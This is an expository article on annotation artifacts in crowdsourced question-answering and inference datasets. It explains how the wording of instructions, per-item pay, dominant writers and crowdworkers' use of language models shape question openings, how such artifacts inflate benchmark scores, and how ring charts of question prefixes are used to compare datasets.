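# Annotation artifacts in crowdsourced question-answering datasets, and what question openings reveal about them

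## How crowdsourced question-answering datasets are made and what counts as an artifact

A question-answering dataset is a collection of questions with their correct answers, usually accompanied by a text that contains the answer. Researchers train a language model on one part of the dataset and test it on another, using the share of test questions it answers correctly to measure how well it understands text. Training takes more examples than a research group can easily write, so dataset builders often hire crowdworkers, people who do short tasks for pay on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowdworkers write quickly and to instructions, and they fall into habits of phrasing. A model trained on their questions can learn to use those habits to find answers, and its score then overstates how well it understands text. The habits are easiest to see in question openings, such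 as "what is the" or "how many", because openings are easy to count.

### From the worker's screen to the score

The main benchmark for reading comprehension in the late 2010s was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe how they collected its 107,785 questions. Workers saw one paragraph of a Wikipedia article at a time and were asked to spend about four minutes on it and write five questions. They typed each question, then highlighted the shortest span, or stretch of text, in the paragraph that answered it. An on-screen reminder told them to avoid the paragraph's own words, and the page blocked copying and pasting. Workers earned $9 an hour. The sample screen is headed "Paragraph 1 of 43", so a worker who finished that article at the suggested pace would have written a question every 48 seconds for nearly three hours.

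One SQuAD paragraph about precipitation explains that "droplets coalesce via collision with other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". The dataset pairs it with the question "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" and the answer "within a cloud". The worker who wrote the question changed "collision" to "collide" but kept "droplets", "ice crystals" and "precipitation" from the paragraph. For questions used to test models, at least two more workers marked an answer without seeing the first answer.

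Suppose a model returns "a cloud". Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 if it is not, while F1 gives credit for shared words. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts on its platform for models and datasets, first puts both answers into lower case and strips out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". That leaves "cloud" for the model and "within cloud" for the worker. The two differ, so exact match is 0. For F1 the script counts the words they have in common, here one. Precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, is 1/1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the model found, is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

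F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

If another worker had marked just "cloud", the model would get full marks on both scores, because the script takes the best result over all reference answers for each question before averaging over questions. Human answers scored only 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1 when Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one worker's answers with the others', mostly because workers disagreed about where a phrase begins or ends ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough").

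Both scores compare only strings of words, so a model that infers where droplets meet ice crystals gets the same mark for the same answer as one that returns the last phrase of the sentence sharing the most words with the question.

### What the questioner gets to see

SQuAD workers write each question while looking at the answer, which makes it hard to avoid borrowing wording from the text. Other dataset builders changed this setup in different ways.

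To build *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired two workers in a conversation about a passage that both could read. When the questioner typed a word from the passage, the interface showed an alert to paraphrase it. The answerer highlighted a supporting span and edited it into a natural reply, so "How many?" could get the answer "Three" even where the passage only lists three names. Because each question builds on the last, CoQA's questions are short, averaging 5.5 words against 10.1 in SQuAD. Reddy and colleagues also charted the first three words of the questions in both datasets to show how differently they begin.

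*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) kept the dialogue but hid the text from the questioner. A "student" saw a Wikipedia article's first paragraph and the title of one of its sections, while a "teacher" saw the whole section and replied with spans from it. Students who did not know the answer could not paraphrase the sentence containing it, and Choi and colleagues expected this to reduce the role of string matching. But students who were making no progress resorted to asking whether there was anything else of interest, and in a sample of 100 hand-labelled questions, 11 were of this type.

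Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) built *NewsQA* from CNN articles and split the work between three separate groups. The first wrote questions after seeing only a headline and a few summary points, the second looked for answers in the full article, and the third chose between answers where the second group disagreed. The researchers threw out questions that overlapped too much with the summary. They then labelled 1,000 questions from NewsQA and 1,000 from SQuAD by hand and judged that matching words was enough to answer 32.7% of the NewsQA questions and 39.8% of the SQuAD questions. The improvement is modest given the extra work, and some of it may come from the difference between news stories and encyclopedia paragraphs.

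*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses anonymised Google queries from people who wanted to know something, rather than questions written for the dataset. Annotators only looked for the answers, on a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The researchers kept only queries of eight words or more that matched certain patterns. Several of these patterns require "who", "when" or "where" at the start, and the patterns exclude questions beginning with "how to", so a count of question openings in the dataset reflects this filter as well as what people searched for.

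| Dataset | What the questioner sees | Form of the answer | Questions | Without an answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (first version) | The whole paragraph | Span | 107,785 | None, by design |
| CoQA | The whole passage | Free text, with a supporting span | 127,000 | 1.3% |
| QuAC | Section title and the article's first paragraph | Span | 98,407 | 20.2% |
| NewsQA | Headline and summary points | Span | 119,633 | 9.5% |
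| Natural Questions | No text; a search-engine user typed the query | Paragraph or table, and a short answer where there is one | 323,045 | 51% |

The last column shows that people who cannot see the text ask many questions that it does not answer. The dataset builder has to pay for those questions too.

### Multiple-choice questions

Many datasets offer a list of options instead of a passage to search. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) borrow terms from educational testing to describe these items. The question is the stem, and the choices are the best answer and the distractors. Somebody has to write distractors that are wrong but plausible. For *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data* (2021), workers had to write wrong options that would seem right to someone who had not read the passage carefully.

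For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) drew related concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They gave each worker a starting concept, such as "river", and three places linked to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each place, the worker wrote a question that it answered and the other two did not. One worker asked where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is "waterfall", and "bridge" and "valley" serve as distractors. The worker then added two more distractors, in this case "pebble" and "mountain", picking one from ConceptNet and inventing the other. Talmor and colleagues told workers not to use words that give the answer away, such as "open" when the answer is "door". They had less control over who wrote the questions, and ten of the 122 people who took part wrote more than 85% of them.

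On a multiple-choice question, a student who does not know the answer may pick the odd one out, and a model can do the same. Balepur and colleagues audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for such clues, for copies of the items on the web, and for faulty writing. They found that these flaws persist, especially in items that crowdworkers or programs wrote.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and ordinary English

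The term "annotation artifacts" came from a related task, natural language inference, in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses and used only which words and word pairs occurred in them. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with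 more varied sources, it labelled 52 to 54% correctly, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy.

The telltale words suggest how workers saved effort. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the people in it were sleeping. To write a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose. To write a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The guidelines included an example caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, and both "outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most typical of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers, but they did not test this by running the task without it.

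Replacing the crowdworkers with language models produced stronger artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. A stronger classifier, again shown only the hypotheses, correctly labeled 86 to 96% of the model-written ones, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 sentence pairs.

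An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people wrote or collected it and that predicts the answer without being part of the skill under test. An artifact does not make any single item wrong. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "A woman is not taking money" may be a good contradiction, but it is a problem that so many contradictions are worded like it.

A model takes a shortcut when it reaches the right answer on a dataset by relying on a regularity instead of the intended skill, so that it fails when the regularity is absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) emphasises that failure. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left. The network does very well on new images with the same layout but drops to guessing when the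 positions change, because it learned positions and ignored shapes. An ordinary benchmark cannot expose this problem, because its builders split one collection at random into training and test parts, and the regularity is present in both. Shortcuts can arise even when annotators are careful, as when a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them because cows actually do stand on grass.

SQuAD's precipitation paragraph also allows a small shortcut. Another of its questions is "What is another main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail?" A program can answer this by taking the list in the paragraph and removing every word that also appears in the question, which leaves only "graupel". This method requires no knowledge of what precipitation is, but it fails on questions that don't repeat the list.

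Some regularities are neither artifacts nor the makings of a shortcut. A question that starts with "when" has a date or a time as its answer because that is what the word means, and a model that ignored this would be reading badly. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way of drawing the line with two probabilities. Take a feature x, such as a word, in an example whose correct label is y, and write Y(X = x) for the label the example would have if one set the feature to x. Leaving out the rest of the sentence, which they average over, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are:

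PN = p( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = p( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label changes when one replaces the feature, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it when judging whether the review is favourable. "Not" has high PN and low PS, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. The same is true of "when" in a question, because changing it to "where" changes the right answer, but the word alone does not determine which date is correct. A word's link to a label can also be partly genuine and partly an artifact. Negation does produce contradictions, but SNLI's workers also used it more often than they needed to.

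The opening "how long" in MC-TACO, a dataset of questions about time, also reflects both English usage and how the dataset was made. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) found that 87.6% of the dataset's questions about the duration of events use "how long", although "What is the duration of" or "For how much time" would do as well. All three duration examples in the workers' instructions used it too, a pattern the paper calls instruction bias. This makes the dataset narrow, since a model tested on it sees few other wordings. To be an annotation artifact in the sense above, the opening would also have to help predict which duration is right, for example if most "how long" questions had an answer in hours while other wordings did not.

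Statistics alone are not enough to make these distinctions. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a small grammar for restaurant reviews to work out when no single phrase would be correlated with a review's verdict. This happens only if several probabilities balance exactly, for example if negated and plain sentences are equally common in both good and bad reviews. In real text, almost every word will be correlated with some answer, so someone who knows the task has to judge which correlations a reader ought to use.

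Studying artifacts in a question-answering dataset involves finding out whether a regularity exists, whether a model can exploit it to get answers right, and whether it has raised the scores that researchers report. Gururangan and colleagues did all three for SNLI. They found regularities by counting words, and showed that a model could exploit them by training a classifier that got 67% of items right without seeing the premise. To test the effect on reported scores, they divided the test set into easy items, which this classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong, and ran three full inference models on each part. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard items may be harder for other reasons too, and the easy ones include real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal, so the 14-point drop from the overall score to the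 hard score is only a rough guide to how much the artifacts had added.

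## Why crowdworkers' questions begin alike

SNLI's workers wrote "nobody" because it is a quick way to contradict a caption. People who write questions also save effort, often by reusing the first few words. Someone who has just written "What is the name of the river?" can produce another question by changing the last word. Paying workers per question encourages this habit. In many datasets, a few people write most of the questions, so one person's favourite opening can appear in thousands of them. All the writers also read the same examples before they start, so they may come to share a favourite.

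### Payment by the item

On Mechanical Turk, a researcher usually offers a fixed sum per task, so a worker who finishes sooner earns more per hour. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied how people cut corners in this work. They asked 73 workers to write challenging multiple-choice questions about the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, collected 1,225 questions, and recorded keystrokes and working time. They then scored each worker on several signs of low effort, including short working time, typing the correct answer before the wrong ones, and copying strings of words from the passage. Another sign was how many words a worker's questions shared, since a writer who has found a construction that works ("which of the following is true?", "what year did [event] happen?") may keep using it.

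Forty-nine of the workers also took cognitive reflection tests, sets of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Those who did worse tended to show more signs of low effort, though the correlations were moderate. Workers did not show noticeably more of these signs on longer passages or after they had written several questions. But Malaviya and colleagues asked people to stop at 32 questions, and workers who write hundreds may behave differently.

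The low-effort questions were also easier to answer without reading the passage properly. A model that never saw the passage chose the right option for 42% of all the questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This model and other similarly limited models did best on questions written by the workers who showed the most signs of low effort.

Malaviya and colleagues did not vary the pay, so their results describe low effort but don't show that paying by the item causes it. Some evidence suggests that incentives change what people write. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues compared two groups who wrote SQuAD-style questions for the same basic pay. One group could also earn a bonus for every valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. The median time per question rose only from 57.2 to 61.5 seconds, but the share of questions that beat the model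 nearly tripled, from 0.63% to 1.86%. Workers in the bonus group also saw the model's answers as they wrote, so money may not account for the whole change.

### A few writers, many questions

One person's favourite phrase can matter in a dataset because few datasets have thousands of equally busy writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained the writers' identities for CommonsenseQA, MultiNLI and OpenBookQA. One person wrote 24% of the 5,457 questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice dataset that workers wrote around given scientific facts. The five most productive writers wrote 53% of OpenBookQA, 70% of CommonsenseQA and 22% of MultiNLI.

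Geva and colleagues use the term annotator bias for patterns in individual writers' work that a model can learn when the same people wrote the training and test data. To test whether these patterns help a model, they trained BERT, a 2018 language model, with and without a code at the start of each item identifying its writer. With the code, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The code contains no information about an item's subject, so it can only help in combination with the writer's habits, such as wording right answers in a particular way.

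A model does not normally get such a code, but it may be able to recognise the writer from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to do this, and it identified the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, and the person who wrote a quarter of OpenBookQA with a score of 0.8. Scores stayed below 0.5 for MultiNLI, where the work was more evenly spread among writers.

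They then tested the model on items written by people whose work was not in its training data. For each dataset, they picked five groups of five people who had written few items, tested on each group's items, and trained on everyone else's. They compared the results with a random split of the same size, in which the same people could appear in both the training and test sets. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half the groups and rose for the rest. The 23-point drop comes from a test set of only about 44 questions and varied by almost 8 points between runs, so the drop in all five groups is better evidence than the size of the largest one.

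To check whether unfamiliar writers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's items into the training data, removing other items to keep its size the same. If the items were hard in themselves, a few examples from the same writer should have made little difference. But accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, while it barely moved on MultiNLI. So in the two question-answering datasets, the model was learning something about the writer. The check used productive writers, not the small groups behind the 12- to 23-point drops, so difficulty may still explain part of those drops. It also doesn't show what the model learned, which could have been a favourite opening, a favourite subject or a way of inventing wrong answers.

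Malaviya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own dataset. In six out of seven tests, accuracy on questions from randomly chosen unseen workers was within one point of accuracy on an ordinary random split. This may be because they limited each worker to 32 questions, so no single style could dominate the training data. Accuracy fell by about three points when they trained only on the workers who copied most from the passage, but training on the workers who repeated themselves most made no difference.

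### Examples in the instructions

Even in a dataset with many writers, many questions can open the same way if the writers all read the same examples first. Parmar and colleagues found this instruction bias in MC-TACO's "how long" questions. They looked for it in 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, whose original instructions they could obtain. Workers usually saw only a few examples, about eight on average.

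Parmar and colleagues searched each set of examples by hand for a dominant pattern. They noted every recurring sequence of two or more words, merged sequences that meant the same thing or shared most of their words, and kept the most frequent. The three examples for MC-TACO's questions about duration were "how long did Jack play basketball?", "how long did he do his homework?" and "how long did it take for him to get the Visa?" The researchers widened the shared "how long did" to "how long" followed by any of 20 auxiliary verbs, such as "was", "does" or "will". They searched the dataset for this pattern by string matching, allowing for some synonyms.

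On average, the dominant pattern covered 73% of a dataset's instruction examples and 61% of the items that workers went on to write. The individual datasets vary a good deal:

| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of training questions | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the name", with variants such as "full name" | 36% | 57% | 60% |
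| MC-TACO (duration) | "How long" + auxiliary | 100% | No training set | 88% |
| DROP | "How many" + field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| HotpotQA | "In", "of" or "from" + "which" or "what" + auxiliary | 88% | 54% | 54% |
| QASC | "What" + auxiliary | 57% | 49% | 47% |
| MultiRC | "What" + auxiliary | 14% | 38% | 42% |

The averages overstate the influence of the instruction examples, because some of the patterns are so broad that they would be common in any set of English questions. In MultiRC, a dataset of questions that require information from several sentences, only one of the seven instruction examples begins with "what" and an auxiliary, but about 40% of the questions do. Crowdworkers probably didn't get this from a single example, since people often begin questions with "what is" and "what did".

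Quoref is better evidence because its task does not call for the wording used in its instructions. It tests whether a reader can work out which person or thing an expression such as "she" or "the captain" refers to, and "Who" would do for any question about a person. Yet four of its 11 instruction examples use the "What is the name" pattern, and so do well over half the questions in the dataset. Parmar and colleagues also point out that QASC and HotpotQA both require a reader to combine several facts, yet their most common openings differ, and each matches its own dataset's instructions.

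Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether the examples cause the openings. They asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, Quoref and MC-TACO's duration questions, using the instructions either with or without the examples. With the examples, 68% of the duration questions began with "how long", compared with 38% without them. The share of Quoref questions that began with "what is the name" rose from 8% without the examples to 32% with them. The students also used fewer patterns when they had seen examples, four instead of ten for duration and five instead of nine for Quoref.

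With so few people, the exact percentages mean little, but in both tasks they moved a long way in the expected direction. The 38% also shows that "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration, even for someone who has seen no examples. Both real datasets are more repetitive than anything the students wrote. The students wrote only five questions per task, while crowdworkers who write hundreds for money have more reason to settle into a routine, so pay and the small number of writers may account for some of the difference.

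### Whether the shared openings raise scores

Parmar and colleagues next tested whether models do better on questions that follow the pattern. They took seven of the datasets and split each into questions with the dominant pattern and questions without it. They then trained models in two ways, on the pattern questions alone and on the full training set. For most datasets they used T5, a general language model, in a base version with 220 million parameters and a large version with 770 million. For DROP, which requires arithmetic on numbers in a passage, they used a specialised model called NumNet+. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for NumNet+ on DROP and T5-base on the rest:

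| Dataset | Trained on pattern questions: score with pattern | Score without pattern | Trained on everything: score with pattern | Score without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 30.5 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 26.9 |
| DROP | 75.7 | 31.8 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| MultiRC | 40.5 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| PIQA | 20.7 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Quoref | 85.9 | 66.0 | 86.7 | 73.1 |
| ROPES | 57.0 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 48.7 |
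| SciQA | 80.7 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Average | 55.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 | 52.4 |

With the full training set, the average score is about 7% lower, in relative terms, on questions without the pattern, and T5-large's score is about 3% lower. Parmar and colleagues conclude that instruction bias inflates scores and that larger models are less sensitive to it.

The conclusion about size is shaky. The 7% includes DROP and the 3% does not, because NumNet+ comes in only one size. Without DROP, the gap is about 10% for T5-base and 3% for T5-large, but much of that difference comes from ROPES, where just 42 test questions have the pattern. Without ROPES as well, the gaps are about 8% and 5%. BART, another language model that Parmar and colleagues tested, had a gap of about 10% at both sizes.

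Results on DROP also complicate the conclusion about inflated scores. When NumNet+ trained only on pattern questions, its score on the others was 58% lower. When it trained on all the questions, the gap vanished, and it did slightly better on those without the pattern. The answer to a "how many" question is a number, so a model trained only on such questions gets no practice at returning a name. Its failure on other questions therefore suggests gaps in the training data at least as much as a shortcut. Results on SciQA, a set of science questions, are another reason not to read too much into a common opening. The dominant pattern appears in 84% of its test questions, but the score is almost the same with and without it.

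Quoref's gap remained after full training, at 13.6 points for T5-base and 11 for T5-large. The opening itself may have caused it, or "What is the name" questions may be easier, since a name is usually a short answer with clear boundaries and other answers may be longer or vaguer. Parmar and colleagues could not compare the pattern's frequency with its frequency in questions people had asked without instructions, because they knew of no such collection for reasoning this complex.

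### Guidelines for conversations

*Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) separates the wording of items from their difficulty by changing only the wording. It uses CCPE-M, a collection of conversations in which a trained person plays a digital assistant and asks a user about their taste in films. The assistants' guidelines are 324 words long, and 20 of those words are forms of "like". The word passed from the guidelines to users who had never read them. Assistants used it in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of users used it in their reply.

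Hansen and Søgaard confirmed the last step with a small experiment. They asked crowdworkers to imagine that someone had asked which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and collected 40 replies for each verb. People were much more likely to use a verb if it had been in the question.

The researchers then trained BERT to recognise sentences in which a user states a preference, and replaced "like" in the test sentences with other expressions. F1 was 79.1 with "like", 78.8 with "love" and 73.8 with "am out of this world passionate about", though some of that last drop may come from the oddity of the phrase. On sentences from Reddit discussions of films, F1 was 65.9, about 13 points lower than on the original test sentences. Replacing a fifth of the "likes" in the training data with other expressions recovered only 1.6 of those points, which suggests that most of the loss came from other differences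 between the two sources.

Crowdworkers sometimes keep to their habits despite the guidelines. Hansen and Søgaard also studied Taskmaster-1, a collection of conversations about booking cinema tickets whose makers used two sets of guidelines. One listed the film, then the city, then the cinema, and the other reversed the list. The film came up before the city in 75% of conversations under the first set and 57% under the second. But the film still came before the cinema in 88% and 86%, and the city before the cinema in 90% and 92%. People seem to prefer to name the cinema last, even when the guidelines list it first.

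### Workers who use language models

Since 2023, crowdworkers have also been able to save effort by having a chatbot write their text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, were the first to measure this on Mechanical Turk, using a summarisation task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports their estimate as 33 to 46% of workers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports an estimate of about a third from a follow-up on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing them the source text as an image so they could not copy it, reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%.

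Xu and Malkin repeated the exercise in the summer of 2025 with a short survey about drones. They counted someone as a suspected model user if the person admitted it or if the survey page recorded a telltale pattern of copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been the same people. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

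Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they took to be model-written, and 14 of the 44 said that one of the signs was close similarity between different workers' answers.

This similarity matters for datasets because a model can have the same effect as a single writer who does a very large share of the work. On Prolific, summaries that a classifier judged to be model-written scored 46% on a measure of homogeneity, against 27% for the rest. That comparison is partly circular, since the classifier picked out texts that resembled known model output. Xu and Malkin avoided this problem by identifying model users mainly from their behaviour. They also found that suspected model-written answers used more similar words than the others,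 although they covered more themes. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected model users chose a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist.

None of these workers was writing questions for a dataset. Bartolo and colleagues studied that task, but with a model they provided. Workers could ask for a suggested question, then accept, edit or reject it. With suggestions from a model trained on SQuAD, the median time per question fell from 57 to 37.5 seconds, and the resulting questions were about as useful for training as those written without help. Bartolo and colleagues did not measure how the questions began, but they found that the standard way of generating text, which looks for the most probable wording, produced questions too similar to each other, so they switched to a more random method.

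Direct comparisons between human-written and model-written questions are small and do not all agree. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024) collected commonsense questions in Indonesian and Sundanese. The human-written set contained 8,596 different words and the model-written set 6,677. Given the topic of crackers, people asked about particular local kinds, while the model asked what crackers are usually made of. In *ProMQA* (2024), a dataset of questions about cooking videos, 50 human-written questions were about as varied as samples of 50 machine-written ones. But one person wrote all 50 human questions, so this comparison gives little evidence about how varied a crowd's questions would be.

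Quality checks may not remove model-written questions, because readers may prefer them. *AGENT-CQ* (2024) compared model-written questions with crowdworkers' questions from ClariQ, a collection of questions that a search engine might ask to clarify a request. Human judges ranked the crowdworkers' questions as the least helpful. A dataset builder who wants variety has to ask for it separately. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which used models to write requests to an AI assistant, added a stage that deliberately varied the wording. Afterwards, the most common five-word opening began at most 3.6% of the requests.

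## Counting question openings to compare datasets

Parmar and colleagues looked for one pattern in each dataset, and they needed the workers' instructions to know what to look for. A researcher who counts every opening can do without the instructions and can compare any two datasets whose questions are public. The procedure has six steps:

1. Put all the questions into lower case and strip out the punctuation, so that "What" and "what" count as the same word.
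2. Split each question into words.
3. Keep the first n words, which form the question's opening, or prefix. With n = 3, this is a trigram prefix.
4. Count how many questions have each opening.
5. Divide each count by the number of questions. The resulting shares make up the dataset's prefix distribution.
6. Draw the shares as a ring chart, also known as a sunburst. The inner ring has one arc for each first word, and the arc's angle matches the word's share. The next ring divides each arc by second word, and so on outwards.

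The CoQA paper prints two sample conversations with 11 questions between them. Some are full sentences, such as "Who is his opponent?" and "What party does he belong to?", and three are very short: "How many?", "Who?" and "Where?" Counting their openings gives different results for different values of n:

| Words kept | Questions long enough | Different openings | Most common opening |
|---|---|---|---|
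| 1 | 11 | 6 | "who", 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | "who is", 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | None occurs twice |

The same questions look fairly repetitive with one word and completely varied with three.

### Choices that change the picture

Longer openings are rarer, so shares are comparable only when the openings have the same number of words. "What is the name" and its variants begin 60% of Quoref's test questions, while the most common five-word opening in *Loyal Agents* begins at most 3.6% of the requests. Part of that gap comes from counting four words in one case and five in the other.

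A researcher can either drop questions with fewer than n words or keep them as openings, with a marker for the end of the question. Dropping them at n = 3 removes three of the 11 questions in the CoQA sample, and very short questions help distinguish a conversation from a list of separate questions. Hashemi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *ANTIQUE*, avoided the problem by removing questions of fewer than three words before they built their dataset.

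The way a program handles contractions also affects the counts. "What's his name?" begins with "what's his name" if the program splits text at spaces, "what 's his" if it treats the contraction as two words, and "what is his" if it expands the contraction. A dataset in a chatty style can therefore seem to have openings that a formal dataset lacks, even when the questions differ only in their use of contractions.

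Some dataset builders remove questions because of how they begin. For *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations*, Michael, Stanovsky and colleagues (2017) paid workers to write as many questions as they could about single sentences. They told the workers not to write yes/no questions, and later deleted every question that did not start with a question word such as "who", "what" or "how", because they found these to be low quality. After they also removed redundant questions, 107,880 of the 132,660 valid questions remained. A count of openings in the remaining questions will therefore show no "did" or "is", even if workers wrote questions that began with those words.

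The count is still informative about openings that the filter allowed, such as "what kind" and "what type", which begin 8.5% of the questions. Workers used them to ask about words that modify a noun, as in "What kind of speed is it?" for a sentence about top wind speed. Pay rose with each additional valid question, and these openings make it quick to write another question because they fit almost any noun, but Michael and colleagues did not test whether the bonus was why workers used them.

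Most charts also leave out rare openings, since thousands of thin slices would be unreadable. If a chart shows only the 40 most common openings, scaled to fill the circle, it looks complete however many questions are missing. An opening that isn't on the chart may still be in the dataset.

Dataset size also affects the number of different openings. A collection of 100,000 questions will contain more different openings than one of 2,000, even if the same people wrote both in the same way, because a larger sample includes more rare phrases. A fair comparison uses random samples of equal size from each dataset.

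Lists of frequent phrases sometimes cover the whole question rather than just its opening. *ESTER* (Han, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a dataset about how events in news stories relate to each other, lists the most frequent one-, two- and three-word phrases anywhere in a question, after removing common words that carry little information. The list contains "included" for questions about the parts of an event and "not" for questions about what would have happened otherwise. Such words help identify the type of question, but many come too late in the sentence to appear in a chart of openings.

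### Ring charts from VQA to CoQA

The chart became popular through work on questions about images. *VQA* (2015) introduced a large dataset in which crowdworkers wrote questions about photographs and cartoon-like "abstract scenes". The paper has a ring chart for each kind of picture, based on the first four words of the questions. The chart for photographs uses a random sample of 60,000 questions, while the chart for abstract scenes uses all the questions about them. White areas stand for words too rare to draw, and their size shows how much is missing.

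The two charts look much alike, with "what is", "is there", "how many" and "does the" prominent in both. *VQA* takes this as a sign that abstract scenes prompt the same types of question as photographs. But the similarity could come from the task as much as from the pictures, because workers used the same interface for both and had the same instructions, to stump a "smart robot" that could recognise objects.

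*Visual Genome* (2016), which has 1.7 million questions about images, credits VQA for the chart but shortened the openings to three words. Its builders wanted all their question categories to be well represented, so its spread of openings partly reflects that goal. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), which collected questions that blind people asked about photographs, extended the openings to six words.

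In the CoQA paper, Reddy and colleagues used the chart to compare the frequent trigram prefixes of questions in CoQA and SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 version of SQuAD that adds questions the paragraph does not answer. "What" questions make up nearly half of SQuAD, while CoQA's questions are spread over more types. "Did", "was", "is", "does" and "and" are all frequent first words in CoQA but do not appear in SQuAD's chart. Almost every sector of the CoQA chart also contains a pronoun such as "he", "she" or "it", which SQuAD's questions do not use to refer back to earlier ones. CoQA's questions are also only about half as long as SQuAD's, which fits the same pattern because a person who has just asked about a candidate can follow up with "Where?"

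Reddy and colleagues expected more variety in CoQA than in SQuAD because CoQA's workers could write answers freely, whereas SQuAD's had to mark a span of the passage. About a third of CoQA's answers do not match a span, but in 100 conversations that the researchers checked, 79% of those answers were "yes" or "no". Overall, "yes" and "no" make up 19.8% of CoQA's answers and 0.1% of SQuAD's. A SQuAD worker had little reason to write "Did she plan to have any visitors?", because the paragraph would rarely contain the word "yes" to highlight.

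The follow-up format accounts for much of the remaining difference. In a sample of 150 CoQA questions, only 30.5% could be understood on their own. Another 49.7% used a word such as "he" or "it" for something mentioned earlier, and 19.8% depended on the conversation without such a word, as "Where?" does. The chart therefore mainly reflects the two tasks' different rules. It is not evidence that CoQA's workers were more inventive than SQuAD's or less likely to fall into a routine.

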